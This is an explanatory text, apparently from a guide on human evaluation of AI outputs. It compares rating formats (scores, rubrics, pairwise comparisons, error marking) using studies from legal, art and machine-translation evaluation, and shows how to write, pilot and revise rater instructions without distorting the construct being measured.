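> The ratings will determine which answers to health questions need a safety warning. An answer is harmful if an adult who followed it would run a substantially higher risk of illness or injury than someone who followed current medical advice. Raters should assume that the person asking may have any common medical condition, unless the conversation rules it out. Distress, rudeness and harm to other people do not count. Raters see the whole conversation and judge the last answer. They apply this definition regardless of their own views on fasting or dieting, and a physician settles cases that it does not cover. If both "harmful" and "not harmful" are still reasonable,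 raters mark both, and the answer gets a warning. The results apply to English-language conversations with adults.

Under this statement, the fasting reply is probably harmful, because diabetes is common and the reply does not account for it. The three people who said no had no way of knowing they should consider diabetes. A statement for descriptive annotation would have to replace the definition with a population, such as adult users in a particular country, and specify how many people will rate each answer and whether the result is an average or the full distribution of ratings.

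The people whom the ratings will affect should see the statement while it is still easy to change. Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise the definition later too, when they find part of it too expensive or impractical to measure. The statement should include these changes and the reasons for them. If a team drops emotional distress from "harmful" because its raters couldn't agree on it, agreement will probably improve, but readers need to know that the results no longer cover distress.

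## Choosing between scores, rubrics, comparisons and marked errors

A tenant asks a chatbot to write an email asking the landlord to return a deposit. The draft is polite and well organized, but it gives the landlord 60 days to pay when the lease says 30, and it doesn't mention the photos the tenant took when moving out. Even after evaluators define what makes such an email good, they have to decide whether raters will score the draft, check it against a rubric, compare it with another draft or mark its errors.

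### What the rater does in each format

With an *overall score*, the rater reads the email and gives it one number, say 7 out of 10. The rater may consider any aspect of the email. But the 7 doesn't show whether the rater noticed the wrong deadline, and a mistake like that can be easy to miss when the prose is fluent.

Raters also use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If a strict rater scores every output, the ranking changes little because all the outputs get lower scores. But if each rater scores only some of the outputs, a model can score lower just because it got the strict raters. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn in *Pearmut* that this can happen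 when a rating platform assigns items at random.

With a rubric, the rater answers narrower questions, such as whether the email names the amount owed and gives the right deadline. Raters have less room to differ, which usually reduces noise. But if the rubric's author forgot about the photos, all the raters share the resulting bias. Rubrics can also produce a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression affects every criterion, as may have happened in the depression ratings described earlier.

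In a pairwise comparison, a strict rater and a lenient one can pick the same draft, so differences in strictness don't affect the result. Raters also notice small differences more easily side by side, including differences in length and layout, which a rater in a hurry may use as a shortcut. The choice doesn't show how good either draft is, since a bad draft can beat a worse one. If the rater can't declare a tie, the comparison is a forced choice and loses information, as described earlier.

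With *error marking*, the rater highlights "60 days", labels it a major error, and perhaps marks a clumsy phrase as minor. A formula may then turn the marks into a score. The developer learns exactly what to fix, but a dull email without errors gets the same score as a persuasive one. The rater also has no text to highlight for the missing photos, so the protocol needs a special mark for omissions.

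Raters often disagree about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human error marking on the same translations. The overlap between the marked passages had an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores based on marked errors can also depend on the length of the text. A common formula for translations subtracts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that if a text and its translation are both repeated, the penalty doubles although the quality hasn't changed.

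### Turning comparisons into a scale

Evaluators usually want a score for each model, not a pile of choices. The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each draft a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} .$$

If raters prefer draft A to draft B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's strength exceeds B's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If they prefer B to C two-thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 and the difference is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 that A beats C, or a probability of 86%, even if nobody has compared A with C. With many drafts, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

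This halved the number of comparisons for Zhao and colleagues' experts, who compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 paintings. In the researchers' test with a model judge's choices and Elo ratings (a related method from chess), a ranking from 612 pairs correlated 0.986 with the ranking from all 1,225.

The strengths have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them changes none of the probabilities. They also measure how consistently raters prefer one draft over another, which can differ from how much better it is. If two emails differ only by a missing comma and every rater notices it, the model will give them very different strengths.

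### Lawyers using rubrics and comparisons on the same tasks

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics and comparisons with 51 lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included analyzing a court order and drafting a checklist for a stock purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task.

Judging either format by the other's results would have been circular, so the researchers set an order of quality in advance. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts varied six things together: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared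 each pair. The lawyers alternated between formats from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Win rate (how often an individual lawyer favored the higher level, with ties as half) | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.5 |
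| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The formats differ much more in their correlations than in their win rates, mainly because the correlations pool many judgments. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right only 54% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. The win rates are therefore more useful to someone who can afford only one lawyer per output.

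The rubrics did badly because their criteria rarely separated the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties. Excellent outputs got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Total scores varied widely, so the lawyers weren't simply giving everything high marks. Removing the rubrics' penalty points hardly helped.

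A more likely explanation is that the rubrics covered only part of what the prompts had changed. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched at least one of the six qualities, but most of those were about completeness. A lawyer who thought one output handled an ambiguous clause better may have had no criterion for scoring it higher.

Penalties did matter when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. It gave excellent outputs more positive points on average, but also deducted more from them. It ranked the excellent level above the intermediate level on only 37% of tasks with the deductions, and on 83% without them. Excellent outputs were longer, so they may have contained more to penalize, as with marked errors in translations.

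#### How much of the result is length

The higher-level output was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Length could have influenced the lawyers, but they can't have been choosing by length alone, or their win rate would have been 0.993 instead of 0.669.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-level output in some pairs so that it became longer than the excellent one, which they left unchanged. Twelve of the lawyers then judged their pairs again. Over 300 comparisons, the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

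The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$. Their model assumes that reversing the lengths reverses $L$ and leaves $Q$ alone:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L .$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 0.133$, so $Q = 0.070$. Length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. The remaining share, about 34%, is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 57%.

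The 66% could reflect the lawyers' bias toward length, a real improvement in the lower-level output, or both, and the experiment can't separate them. A longer legal analysis may cover more issues, and Claude may have added useful material when it had to write more. If so, the lawyers were right to change their minds.

With length balanced, the model's estimated win rate for comparisons is 57.0%. At that rate, a majority of 17 judges would be right about 72% of the time, instead of 93%. The 57.0% can't be compared with the rubrics' 54.2%, because the rubric scores came from outputs in which length and quality were still correlated. Nobody scored the rewritten outputs with the rubrics, so the study doesn't show which format better detects quality apart from length.

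The intended order of the levels may also be wrong. An attorney with over 30 years of experience reviewed the method, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher level in 69 and 67 out of 100 pairs from neighboring levels. But the GPT-5.4 check was a pairwise comparison, so it favored differences that show up in comparisons. The lawyers with at least 20 years' experience had a win rate of only 0.557 when comparing and 0.506 with rubrics. This could be chance, since there were only seven of them. They may also have cared less about length, or disagreed with the researchers about what makes legal work excellent.

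Still, these particular rubrics did little better than chance at recovering the intended order, and comparing took less than half as long as using them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from lawyers using length as a shortcut. A different set of rubrics might have done much better.

#### The case for rubrics

A law firm deciding whether to let junior lawyers use a chatbot needs to know whether it misses filing deadlines. A rubric with a criterion for deadlines shows this, but a 67% win rate over another chatbot doesn't. The firm can also check whether raters applied the criterion correctly and see which kinds of task the chatbot handles badly. When the developer releases a new version, the firm can score it without comparing it with every earlier one.

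Ties on a criterion may be correct. If both outputs give the right deadline, both deserve the point. The firm then knows that both meet its standard, although the tie doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the formats, for example by using a rubric to guide lawyers' comparisons. Researchers are also trying to derive rubrics from comparisons that raters have already made. These rubrics might include some of the qualities that experts recognize but don't think to write down beforehand. They could just as easily include a preference for longer responses, so someone would still have to check the criteria against the construct.

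### Why agreement figures from different formats don't compare

The JudgmentBench lawyers' rubric scores had an inter-rater reliability of 0.442. For their comparisons, Yang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.133. These figures don't show that the rubrics were more reliable, because the lawyers behind the rubric figure scored the same output, while those behind the comparison figure mostly saw different outputs written at the same level.

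Agreement can differ between formats even if the same people judge the same items, because the formats give them different numbers of options. If five raters choose labels at random, they will all agree 1.2% of the time with three labels but only 0.16% of the time with five. Agreement can also differ because some raters are stricter than others. Suppose one rater gives two paintings 2 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 5. They disagree on both scores but agree about which painting is better.

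Experts in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed far more often when they compared paintings than when they scored them. They rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and later compared pairs of them, choosing a winner or a tie. Five experts judged each painting or pair on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. All five agreed on 42.4% of the comparisons but only 5.7% of the scores.

To make the figures comparable, the researchers converted each expert's scores into comparisons for the same pairs that the experts had compared directly. If an expert had given one painting a 4 and another a 3, the first won. Equal scores counted as a tie.

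| | Direct comparisons | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five agree, in each format's own units | 42.4% | 5.7% |
| All five agree, after conversion | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa, after conversion | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Comparisons are still unanimous more often, but the gap shrinks from 36.7 percentage points to 13.7, so most of the original gap came from the units. Practice may explain some of the rest, because the experts rated all the paintings before comparing them. The researchers scheduled a two-day break in between but couldn't rule out that familiarity helped.

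Converting scores from a coarse scale into comparisons produces many ties, even where an expert could have said which of two paintings was better. It also hides differences in how strictly evaluators score, which matter if they will reject everything that scores below 3.

The experts spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and about 7 on the ratings. Zhao and colleagues' controls equalize the number of judgments and the number of annotators, but not the hours, which an evaluator has to pay for. A kappa of 0.373 instead of 0.306 may not be worth 15 times the work, especially since the extra hours could go to more raters or more paintings.

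Zhao and colleagues used both ratings and comparisons. They ranked the paintings mostly from the comparisons and set the overall level of the scores with a few paintings that the experts had rated almost identically. With these reference paintings, two methods of calculating the final scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them.

### What machine translation evaluators have tried

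The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has ranked translation systems by human judgment since 2006. Its organizers began with separate scores for accuracy and fluency, switched to rankings in 2008, and replaced those in 2017 with *direct assessment*, in which raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In 2021, the part of the conference that tests automatic metrics adopted *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), in which trained experts mark every error and label its severity and category, such as grammar or mistranslation.

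Direct assessment is quick and doesn't need specialists, but the scores are noisy and tend to reflect fluency more than accuracy. MQM separates systems better and shows what went wrong. But its experts can cost twice as much as other raters, and Kocmi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a rating could cost up to about ten times as much in total.

*Error span annotation* (ESA) was proposed as a compromise. Raters mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into categories, then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the score better informed.

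The researchers tried this on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator. Averaged across raters, the median time per passage was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. ESA put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier MQM evaluation. A new MQM evaluation by other experts agreed with the earlier one equally well. Direct assessment agreed with it less closely. It put the human translation in the second group, while the earlier evaluation had put it alone at the top.

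The effect on agreement is less clear. Scores from two groups of raters correlated at 0.48 under ESA and 0.28 under MQM, but the two MQM groups had used different software. When the same people repeated their ratings two months later, ESA was more consistent by Pearson correlation (0.403 against 0.189) but less consistent by Kendall correlation (0.149 against 0.207). The two measures disagree partly because of the problem of units again, since MQM produces many tied scores and ESA produces few.

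Some experts were also much stricter than others. Those in the earlier MQM evaluation marked an average of 3.37 errors per passage, while those in the new one marked 0.53. The two groups still ranked the systems almost identically, because each group had rated every system.

One check in the study suggests why a final score is useful. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters highlighted the damage 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. But ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 78% under MQM. The ESA raters apparently noticed errors that they didn't mark.

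#### Showing translations side by side

When raters see translations one at a time, they may mark an error in one and miss the same error in another, which makes one system look worse than the other when both made the same mistake. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing two translations together would help. The same three experts judged each translation with ordinary MQM, with MQM side by side, and by choosing the better of the two. The researchers converted all the results to "better", "worse" or "tied" before measuring agreement.

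| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choice only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Tied pairs, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Tied pairs, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

When experts saw two Chinese-to-English translations together, they consistently marked 68% of the errors that both contained, up from 27%. This consistency probably explains the additional ties, since the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Experts also found more major accuracy errors in these translations, including some they had missed before.

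Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than MQM but hardly improved agreement. It also reversed the order of one of the ten pairs of systems, although the difference between those two wasn't statistically significant. All three formats agreed on the order of the other nine. The experts had done the ordinary MQM ratings a year earlier for another project, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled.

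#### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT used ESA for most languages in 2025 and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Automatic metrics ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Current systems may be better than some of the translators, which weakens an old argument against direct assessment, that a low rank for the human translation is a sign of a bad protocol.

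*Beyond Prompts* (2026) still describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT. It also uses a newer protocol, RATE, which has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive version of ESA, in which raters see several translations together but still score each one. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the released data, which cover 48 systems and contain 561,481 marked errors, each labelled as minor or major but not by type. Developers can see where their system failed, but they have to work out the type of error themselves.

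In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the contrastive format on English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and a human translator. Professional translators saw one to four versions at a time. With three versions on screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100.

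The improvement in agreement may be smaller than it looks, because the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring systems also shrank, from 22.4 points to 18.7. When scores are closer together, raters will differ by fewer points even if they are no better at telling translations apart. The stability of the system ranking, which doesn't have this problem, rose only from 0.802 to 0.813. Raters also marked fewer errors per passage, 1.5 instead of 1.9, which could account for some of the time saved.

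The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one version at a time and third when they saw three at once. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen, but they consider the effect too small to matter in practice.

Every system's average score rose when raters saw three versions instead of one. DeepSeek-V3 went from 72.5 to 77.1, Online-B from 72.4 to 76.0, and Mistral-Medium from 70.9 to 76.1. A company that required a score of 75 would have rejected all three systems under the one-version layout and accepted them under the three-version layout, although the translations were the same.

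## Writing and revising instructions for human raters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to use instead of buttermilk in pancakes, and it replies with one sentence telling them to add a tablespoon of lemon juice to a cup of milk and let it stand for five minutes. Two people rate the reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. One gives it a 5 because it works, and the other gives it a 3 because it's so short. The evaluators could tell raters to judge whether the person can now make the pancakes, or they could tell them that a one-sentence reply can't score above 3. Either instruction would probably make the two raters agree, but the second would lower the scores of short replies even when they are helpful.

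This kind of choice recurs because teams usually write instructions in a cycle. They draft them, have two or more people rate a small sample, calculate agreement, discuss the disagreements, add rules for difficult cases and start again. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding data, recommends repeating the process until agreement is adequate. A team that follows this advice can reach adequate agreement just as quickly by adding rules that replace the construct with something else as by adding rules that explain it.

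### Faults in the first draft

Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 guidelines from papers at three language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022. Trained students found faults in 77.09% of them. Only 202 of the 677 papers that involved human evaluation published their guidelines.

To illustrate the faults, Ruan and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad guideline for ranking four summaries of film reviews, one written by a person and three by language models.

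| Fault | Problem in the example | Suggested fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous definition | Raters can't tell whether to judge the summaries against the reviews or against the human-written summary | Tell them to judge all four against the reviews |
| Unclear rating | Raters get the words "relevance", "consistency", "fluency" and "coherence" without definitions | Define each one |
| Unconscious bias | Raters know that the human-written summary comes first | Show the four in random order |
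| Edge cases | Raters don't know what to do with two equally good summaries | Allow ties |
| Prior knowledge | Raters have to use an annotation tool that nobody has explained | Train them to use it |
| Inflexible instructions | Raters score each sentence and combine the scores | Have them judge each summary as a whole |

The example also ignores the reviewers' privacy. A final category covers everything else. Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common faults in the published guidelines. Most of the fixes make the task clearer without changing what raters judge. The last fix in the table restores part of the construct, because coherence depends on how the sentences fit together, so raters can't judge it one sentence at a time.

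A draft can avoid nearly all of these faults and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a rule that gives a 5 to every reply of at least four sentences is clear, covers every case and requires no special knowledge. An apparent fault can also be deliberate. Ruan and colleagues criticize a guideline under which crowdworkers were to use their "subjective judgement" to choose the better of two image captions. That instruction is a problem if the captions have to meet a standard, but may be fine in a survey of what readers like.

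Examples in the instructions can mislead people too. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) looked at the instructions crowdworkers followed to create 14 datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions contained the same short word pattern, which workers could easily copy. Those workers were writing text rather than rating it, but raters could be misled in a similar way. If every example of a 5 is long, they may conclude that length earns a 5. Including a short reply that deserves a 5 and a long one that deserves a 2 would help prevent this.

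### What to do with disagreements in the pilot

Low agreement in a pilot can have several causes, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out, and the agreement score alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise evaluators to examine each disagreement and ask whether the task design, a mistake or an ambiguous instruction caused it, and whether clearer instructions could resolve it at all.

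*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that its guidelines needed to specify whether annotators should label explicit evaluation, implicit evaluation or both. A diner who writes that the soup was awful evaluates it explicitly, while one who writes that it was cold only implies a judgment. Annotators can't be consistent unless they know whether the second comment counts. If researchers studying how diners felt about a restaurant exclude implicit evaluation because annotators find it hard to agree on, the instructions will be clearer and agreement will probably rise, but the labels will omit opinions that diners only implied.

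A new rule clarifies the construct if it follows from the construct statement. Instruction writers can check this by looking for a reply that could gain points under the rule without getting better. If raters reward length, adding three sentences on the history of buttermilk would raise the buttermilk reply's score without helping the person make pancakes. Those sentences would not raise the score if raters judged whether the person can now make pancakes. In the three-part model, both rules reduce rater noise, but the length rule also adds shared bias.

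Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television shows by how violent they were and focused on getting high agreement. They achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll conclude that evaluators shouldn't try to define vague concepts exhaustively, and should rely more on what raters already understand by a word like "violence". That is good advice for a survey of viewers' opinions. A broadcaster enforcing a policy on violence still needs rules, but it could catch results like this by checking its categories against a few well-known shows.

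### Six pairs of researchers and one set of definitions

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia et al., 2023) tested what happens when separate teams go through the cycle with the same material. Six pairs of researchers rated replies to short conversations. The replies came from eight conversational models, including GPT-3, and from the people in the original conversations. Every pair started with the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities: how appropriate a reply is in context, how much information it conveys, and how plausibly a human could have produced it.

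The two researchers in each pair rated 50 replies on a five-point scale without talking to each other, then discussed their ratings for up to 30 minutes. They aimed for a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between two raters, corrected for chance) of 0.7, averaged over the three qualities. The study used a version of kappa that penalizes one-point differences less than larger ones.

Groups 1 and 2 re-rated the same 50 replies in a new order after each discussion, and could move on to new replies only after reaching the target agreement of 0.7, which both pairs did. Groups 3 to 6 rated new replies in every round, for up to five rounds, and none reached the target. Lee and colleagues think that re-rating the same replies helped the first two pairs settle their rules. Some of that learning carried over, because both pairs needed fewer attempts with their second set of replies. But their agreement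 dropped at first on the second set, and they had to discuss and re-rate it once to get back to the target. In these rounds of 50, none of the six pairs reached the target on replies they hadn't already discussed.

#### How the definitions diverged

Each pair settled difficult cases by precedent, and the precedents differed. For information content, Group 1 rated how specific a reply was to the conversation. Its guidelines gave a 5 to the reply "I really miss them, now that they're gone." Group 2 rated how much of the question the reply covered, whether its information was correct and how many sentences it had. Group 2 required at least four sentences for a 5, so this one-sentence reply couldn't have received one.

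Groups 3 and 6 counted the new pieces of information in a reply, while Groups 4 and 5 also considered how the reply fit the conversation. This changed how the models ranked. GPT-3's replies averaged 2.77 for information content under Group 3, tying for last among the ten sources of replies, but averaged 4.31 under Group 4 and came first. A developer looking for an informative model could have rejected or selected GPT-3 depending on which group wrote the guidelines.

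The groups also disagreed about human-likeness. Groups 3 and 6 judged the reply without considering the conversation, so a reply that repeated the other person word for word could get a high score. Groups 4 and 5 would have given it a low score. All six groups judged appropriateness similarly, mainly by whether the reply made sense in the conversation.

#### Passing the guidelines to crowdworkers

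After rating another 400 replies, each pair wrote down its guidelines. Lee and colleagues then recruited crowdworkers who had agreed well with the researchers on a first batch, and had them rate the same 400 replies. The table gives Cohen's kappa between workers.

| Guidelines the workers used | Appropriateness | Information content | Human-likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both used Group 1's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
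| Both used Group 2's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used Group 1's, the other Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The expected pattern was clearest for human-likeness, where workers agreed more when they used the same guidelines, both for groups 1 and 2 and for groups 3 to 6. For appropriateness, where the researchers already had similar ideas, using different guidelines made little difference among groups 3 to 6.

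The figures for information content are harder to interpret. Pairs in which one worker used Group 1's guidelines and the other used Group 2's agreed slightly more (0.13) than pairs in which both used Group 1's (0.09). Among groups 3 to 6, workers who shared guidelines agreed more on average only because of Group 4, whose workers had a kappa of 0.54. Without that group, the average is 0.23 for the same guidelines and 0.26 for different ones. For human-likeness, leaving out Group 4 narrows the gap to 0.30 for the same guidelines and 0.23 for different ones.

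Group 4's workers may have agreed so well because they were rating one general quality three times instead of three separate constructs. Their guidelines defined all three qualities by nearly the same questions: whether the reply made sense, whether it related to the conversation and whether it added anything new. For each source of replies, the three average ratings differed by at most 0.53 points. In Group 3, by contrast, GPT-3's averages for human-likeness and information content were more than two points apart.

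Low agreement among Group 1's workers suggests that much of what the researchers had worked out together was missing from the written guidelines. The workers may also have been less careful than the researchers, although they had passed a screening test and attention checks.

The study has other limits. Each group had only two people, all of them co-authors. Only three crowdworkers qualified to use Group 1's guidelines and four to use Group 2's. Lee and colleagues had also told the groups to write guidelines that would make people's ratings as similar as possible, which may have encouraged them to use easily counted features. The study had no outside measure of informativeness, so it can't show which definition was best. It does show that two groups can each reach a kappa of 0.7 while measuring different things that they both call informativeness.

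### What calibration meetings do to agreement

Many teams hold a calibration meeting, in which raters compare their scores and agree on how to interpret the instructions. Measured agreement can rise a lot afterward. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) had two people rate how well 30 chatbot answers followed a user's working preferences, such as wanting to know who uses a product. Their weighted kappa was 0.27 at first. After the raters discussed where one score ended and the next began, they rated again and their kappa rose to 0.72.

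The raters had re-rated the same 30 answers, however. Suppose two raters agree on 24 of 40 answers (60%) and discuss the other 16. If they later repeat the 24 ratings they agreed on and remember what they decided for 12 of the others, they will agree on 36 of 40 (90%). Yet they may not have learned any rule that applies to other answers, and could still agree on only 60% of new ones. One rater may also have given in to the other during the discussion.

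The 0.72 therefore doesn't measure how well the two raters would agree on new answers, as Yang and Liu acknowledge. The rise also doesn't show that their ratings became more valid. One rater was an author who had supplied some of the preferences, so the other may have adopted that person's reading, which could have been an improvement. Comparing both sets of ratings with an outside standard would help show whether it was. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) made a similar comparison, measuring how much closer seven annotators came to three experts' labels after a workshop.

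Calibration doesn't always help much, even on the same items. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators answered a yes-or-no question about 120 records of AI agents at work, then recalibrated and answered it again. Their agreement rose from 78 records to 89, but their kappa was still only 0.306. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites two studies in which training failed to improve agreement between raters. Weigle, who conducted one of them, argued that training can make each rater more consistent but can't make raters duplicates of each other.

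Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, objects to raters discussing the instructions at all when the aim is to measure reliability. He wants them to work independently, with the same written instructions and nothing else. Otherwise their agreement will be deceptively high, because another team couldn't reproduce it from the instructions. (The experts who rated summaries for the SummEval dataset saw each other's scores, which raises a similar problem.)

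His objection applies to using calibrated raters as evidence that the instructions work. Meetings are still a good way to find problems in the instructions, if the team writes down its decisions. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five conversations with voice assistants, met to discuss ambiguities in the rubric and then rated the main set. They didn't change the rubric's descriptions of each score, and they kept only informal notes on the interpretations they had agreed on. Another team with the same rubric would have to guess at those interpretations.

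### Revising an instruction for helpfulness

Suppose the team with the buttermilk question has agreed on this construct statement: a reply is helpful to the extent that it enables the person to do what they are trying to do, without unnecessary reading or work. Raters should consider everything the person has said, and friendliness doesn't count. The first version of the instruction is:

> Rate how helpful the reply is from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). Consider accuracy, detail and tone.

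The word "tone" contradicts the construct statement, so the team should remove it before the pilot. The pilot produces two difficult cases besides the buttermilk reply. In the first, a user who has mentioned a milk allergy asks for a snack idea, and the chatbot suggests yogurt. One rater gives this a 1, but another, who read only the last message, gives it a 4. In the second, a user asks how long to roast "it", and the chatbot asks what they are roasting. One rater gives this a 4 for good sense, and another gives it a 1 because it doesn't answer the question.

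Three simple rules would remove most of this disagreement. Raters could require four sentences for a 5, read only the last message, and give a 1 to any reply that asks a question. But then the buttermilk reply would lose points, the yogurt suggestion would get a good score, and a chatbot that guessed "45 minutes" would beat one that asked what was in the oven. A better revision is:

> Read the whole conversation and check any facts you are unsure of. How far does the reply get the person toward what they are trying to do?
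>
> 5: They can go ahead now.
> 4: They can go ahead after looking up a small detail or skipping a lot of text they don't need.
> 3: They have made progress but still need something important.
> 2: They have learned little that they can use.
> 1: They are no better off, or following the reply would set them back.
>
> Do not add or subtract points for length or friendliness. If nobody could answer without more information, give a 4 to a reply that asks for it.

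Raters will probably agree less under this version than under the three simple rules, because they still have to judge what the person needs. The final rule is partly a convention, because the construct statement ranks a sensible question above a guess but doesn't specify whether the question deserves a 4 or a 3. The choice favors chatbots that ask more questions, so readers of the results need to know about it.

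#### The revision log

When the team adds a rule, it should record the rule, the reason for it, and any replies that raters might score wrongly by following it.

| Rule | Case that prompted it | Reason | Possible wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No points for length | Buttermilk | The person can already make the pancakes | None found yet |
| Read the whole conversation | Yogurt | The person can't eat the snack | A detail from much earlier may no longer apply |
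| A necessary question gets a 4 | Roasting time | A guess could ruin the meal | The chatbot may ask for something it could have worked out |

If a rule's only justification is that raters kept disagreeing, the rule has probably replaced part of the construct. Lee and colleagues recorded and transcribed their groups' discussions, which let them trace the disagreements over information content to different rules. They accept detailed notes as a substitute. A team that also uses a model judge can use the log to decide what to include in the judge's prompt, though a model may respond differently from human raters to the same wording.

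#### New replies and a second team

After each revision, the team should measure agreement on replies that nobody has discussed. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) requires a roughly random sample of the material, so the team shouldn't leave out the difficult cases.

Using new replies doesn't fully solve the problem if the team keeps revising the instructions until kappa reaches a target. Lee and colleagues estimated that a kappa from 50 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.1. Two raters with a true kappa of 0.65 would then have about a 16% chance of scoring at least 0.70 on one batch, and about a 59% chance of doing so at least once in five batches. The team should therefore finalize the instructions, rate one last sample, and report that result whatever it is.

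A second team can help find a wrong rule that the whole first team has adopted, which rating new replies can't do. The second team writes its own instructions from the construct statement, without seeing the first team's, and rates the same replies. If each team agrees internally but the two disagree, they have probably filled gaps in the statement differently. They can then compare their logs and take the gaps back to whoever is responsible for the statement. Agreement between the teams is more reassuring, but both could still share an unnoticed bias, such as a preference for long replies.

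Raters also need a way to object to a rule. A rater who thinks a rule gives the wrong score should still enter that score, but flag it and add the score they would have given without the rule. This keeps the ratings consistent while showing the team where the rule fails. For example, a rater might flag the score for a chatbot response that asks which pan the user has when the user has already mentioned a cast-iron skillet. The team may then need to clarify what counts as a necessary question. Raters are unlikely to flag anything if their pay depends on agreeing with other raters.

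## Changing the prompt of a model judge

Most of what a team writes for human raters can also go into the prompt of a model judge. The prompt usually contains the rubric, the question or source text, the output under review, and the reply format, such as a number from 1 to 5. Sometimes it includes a few outputs that people have already scored. A program then extracts the score from the judge's reply.

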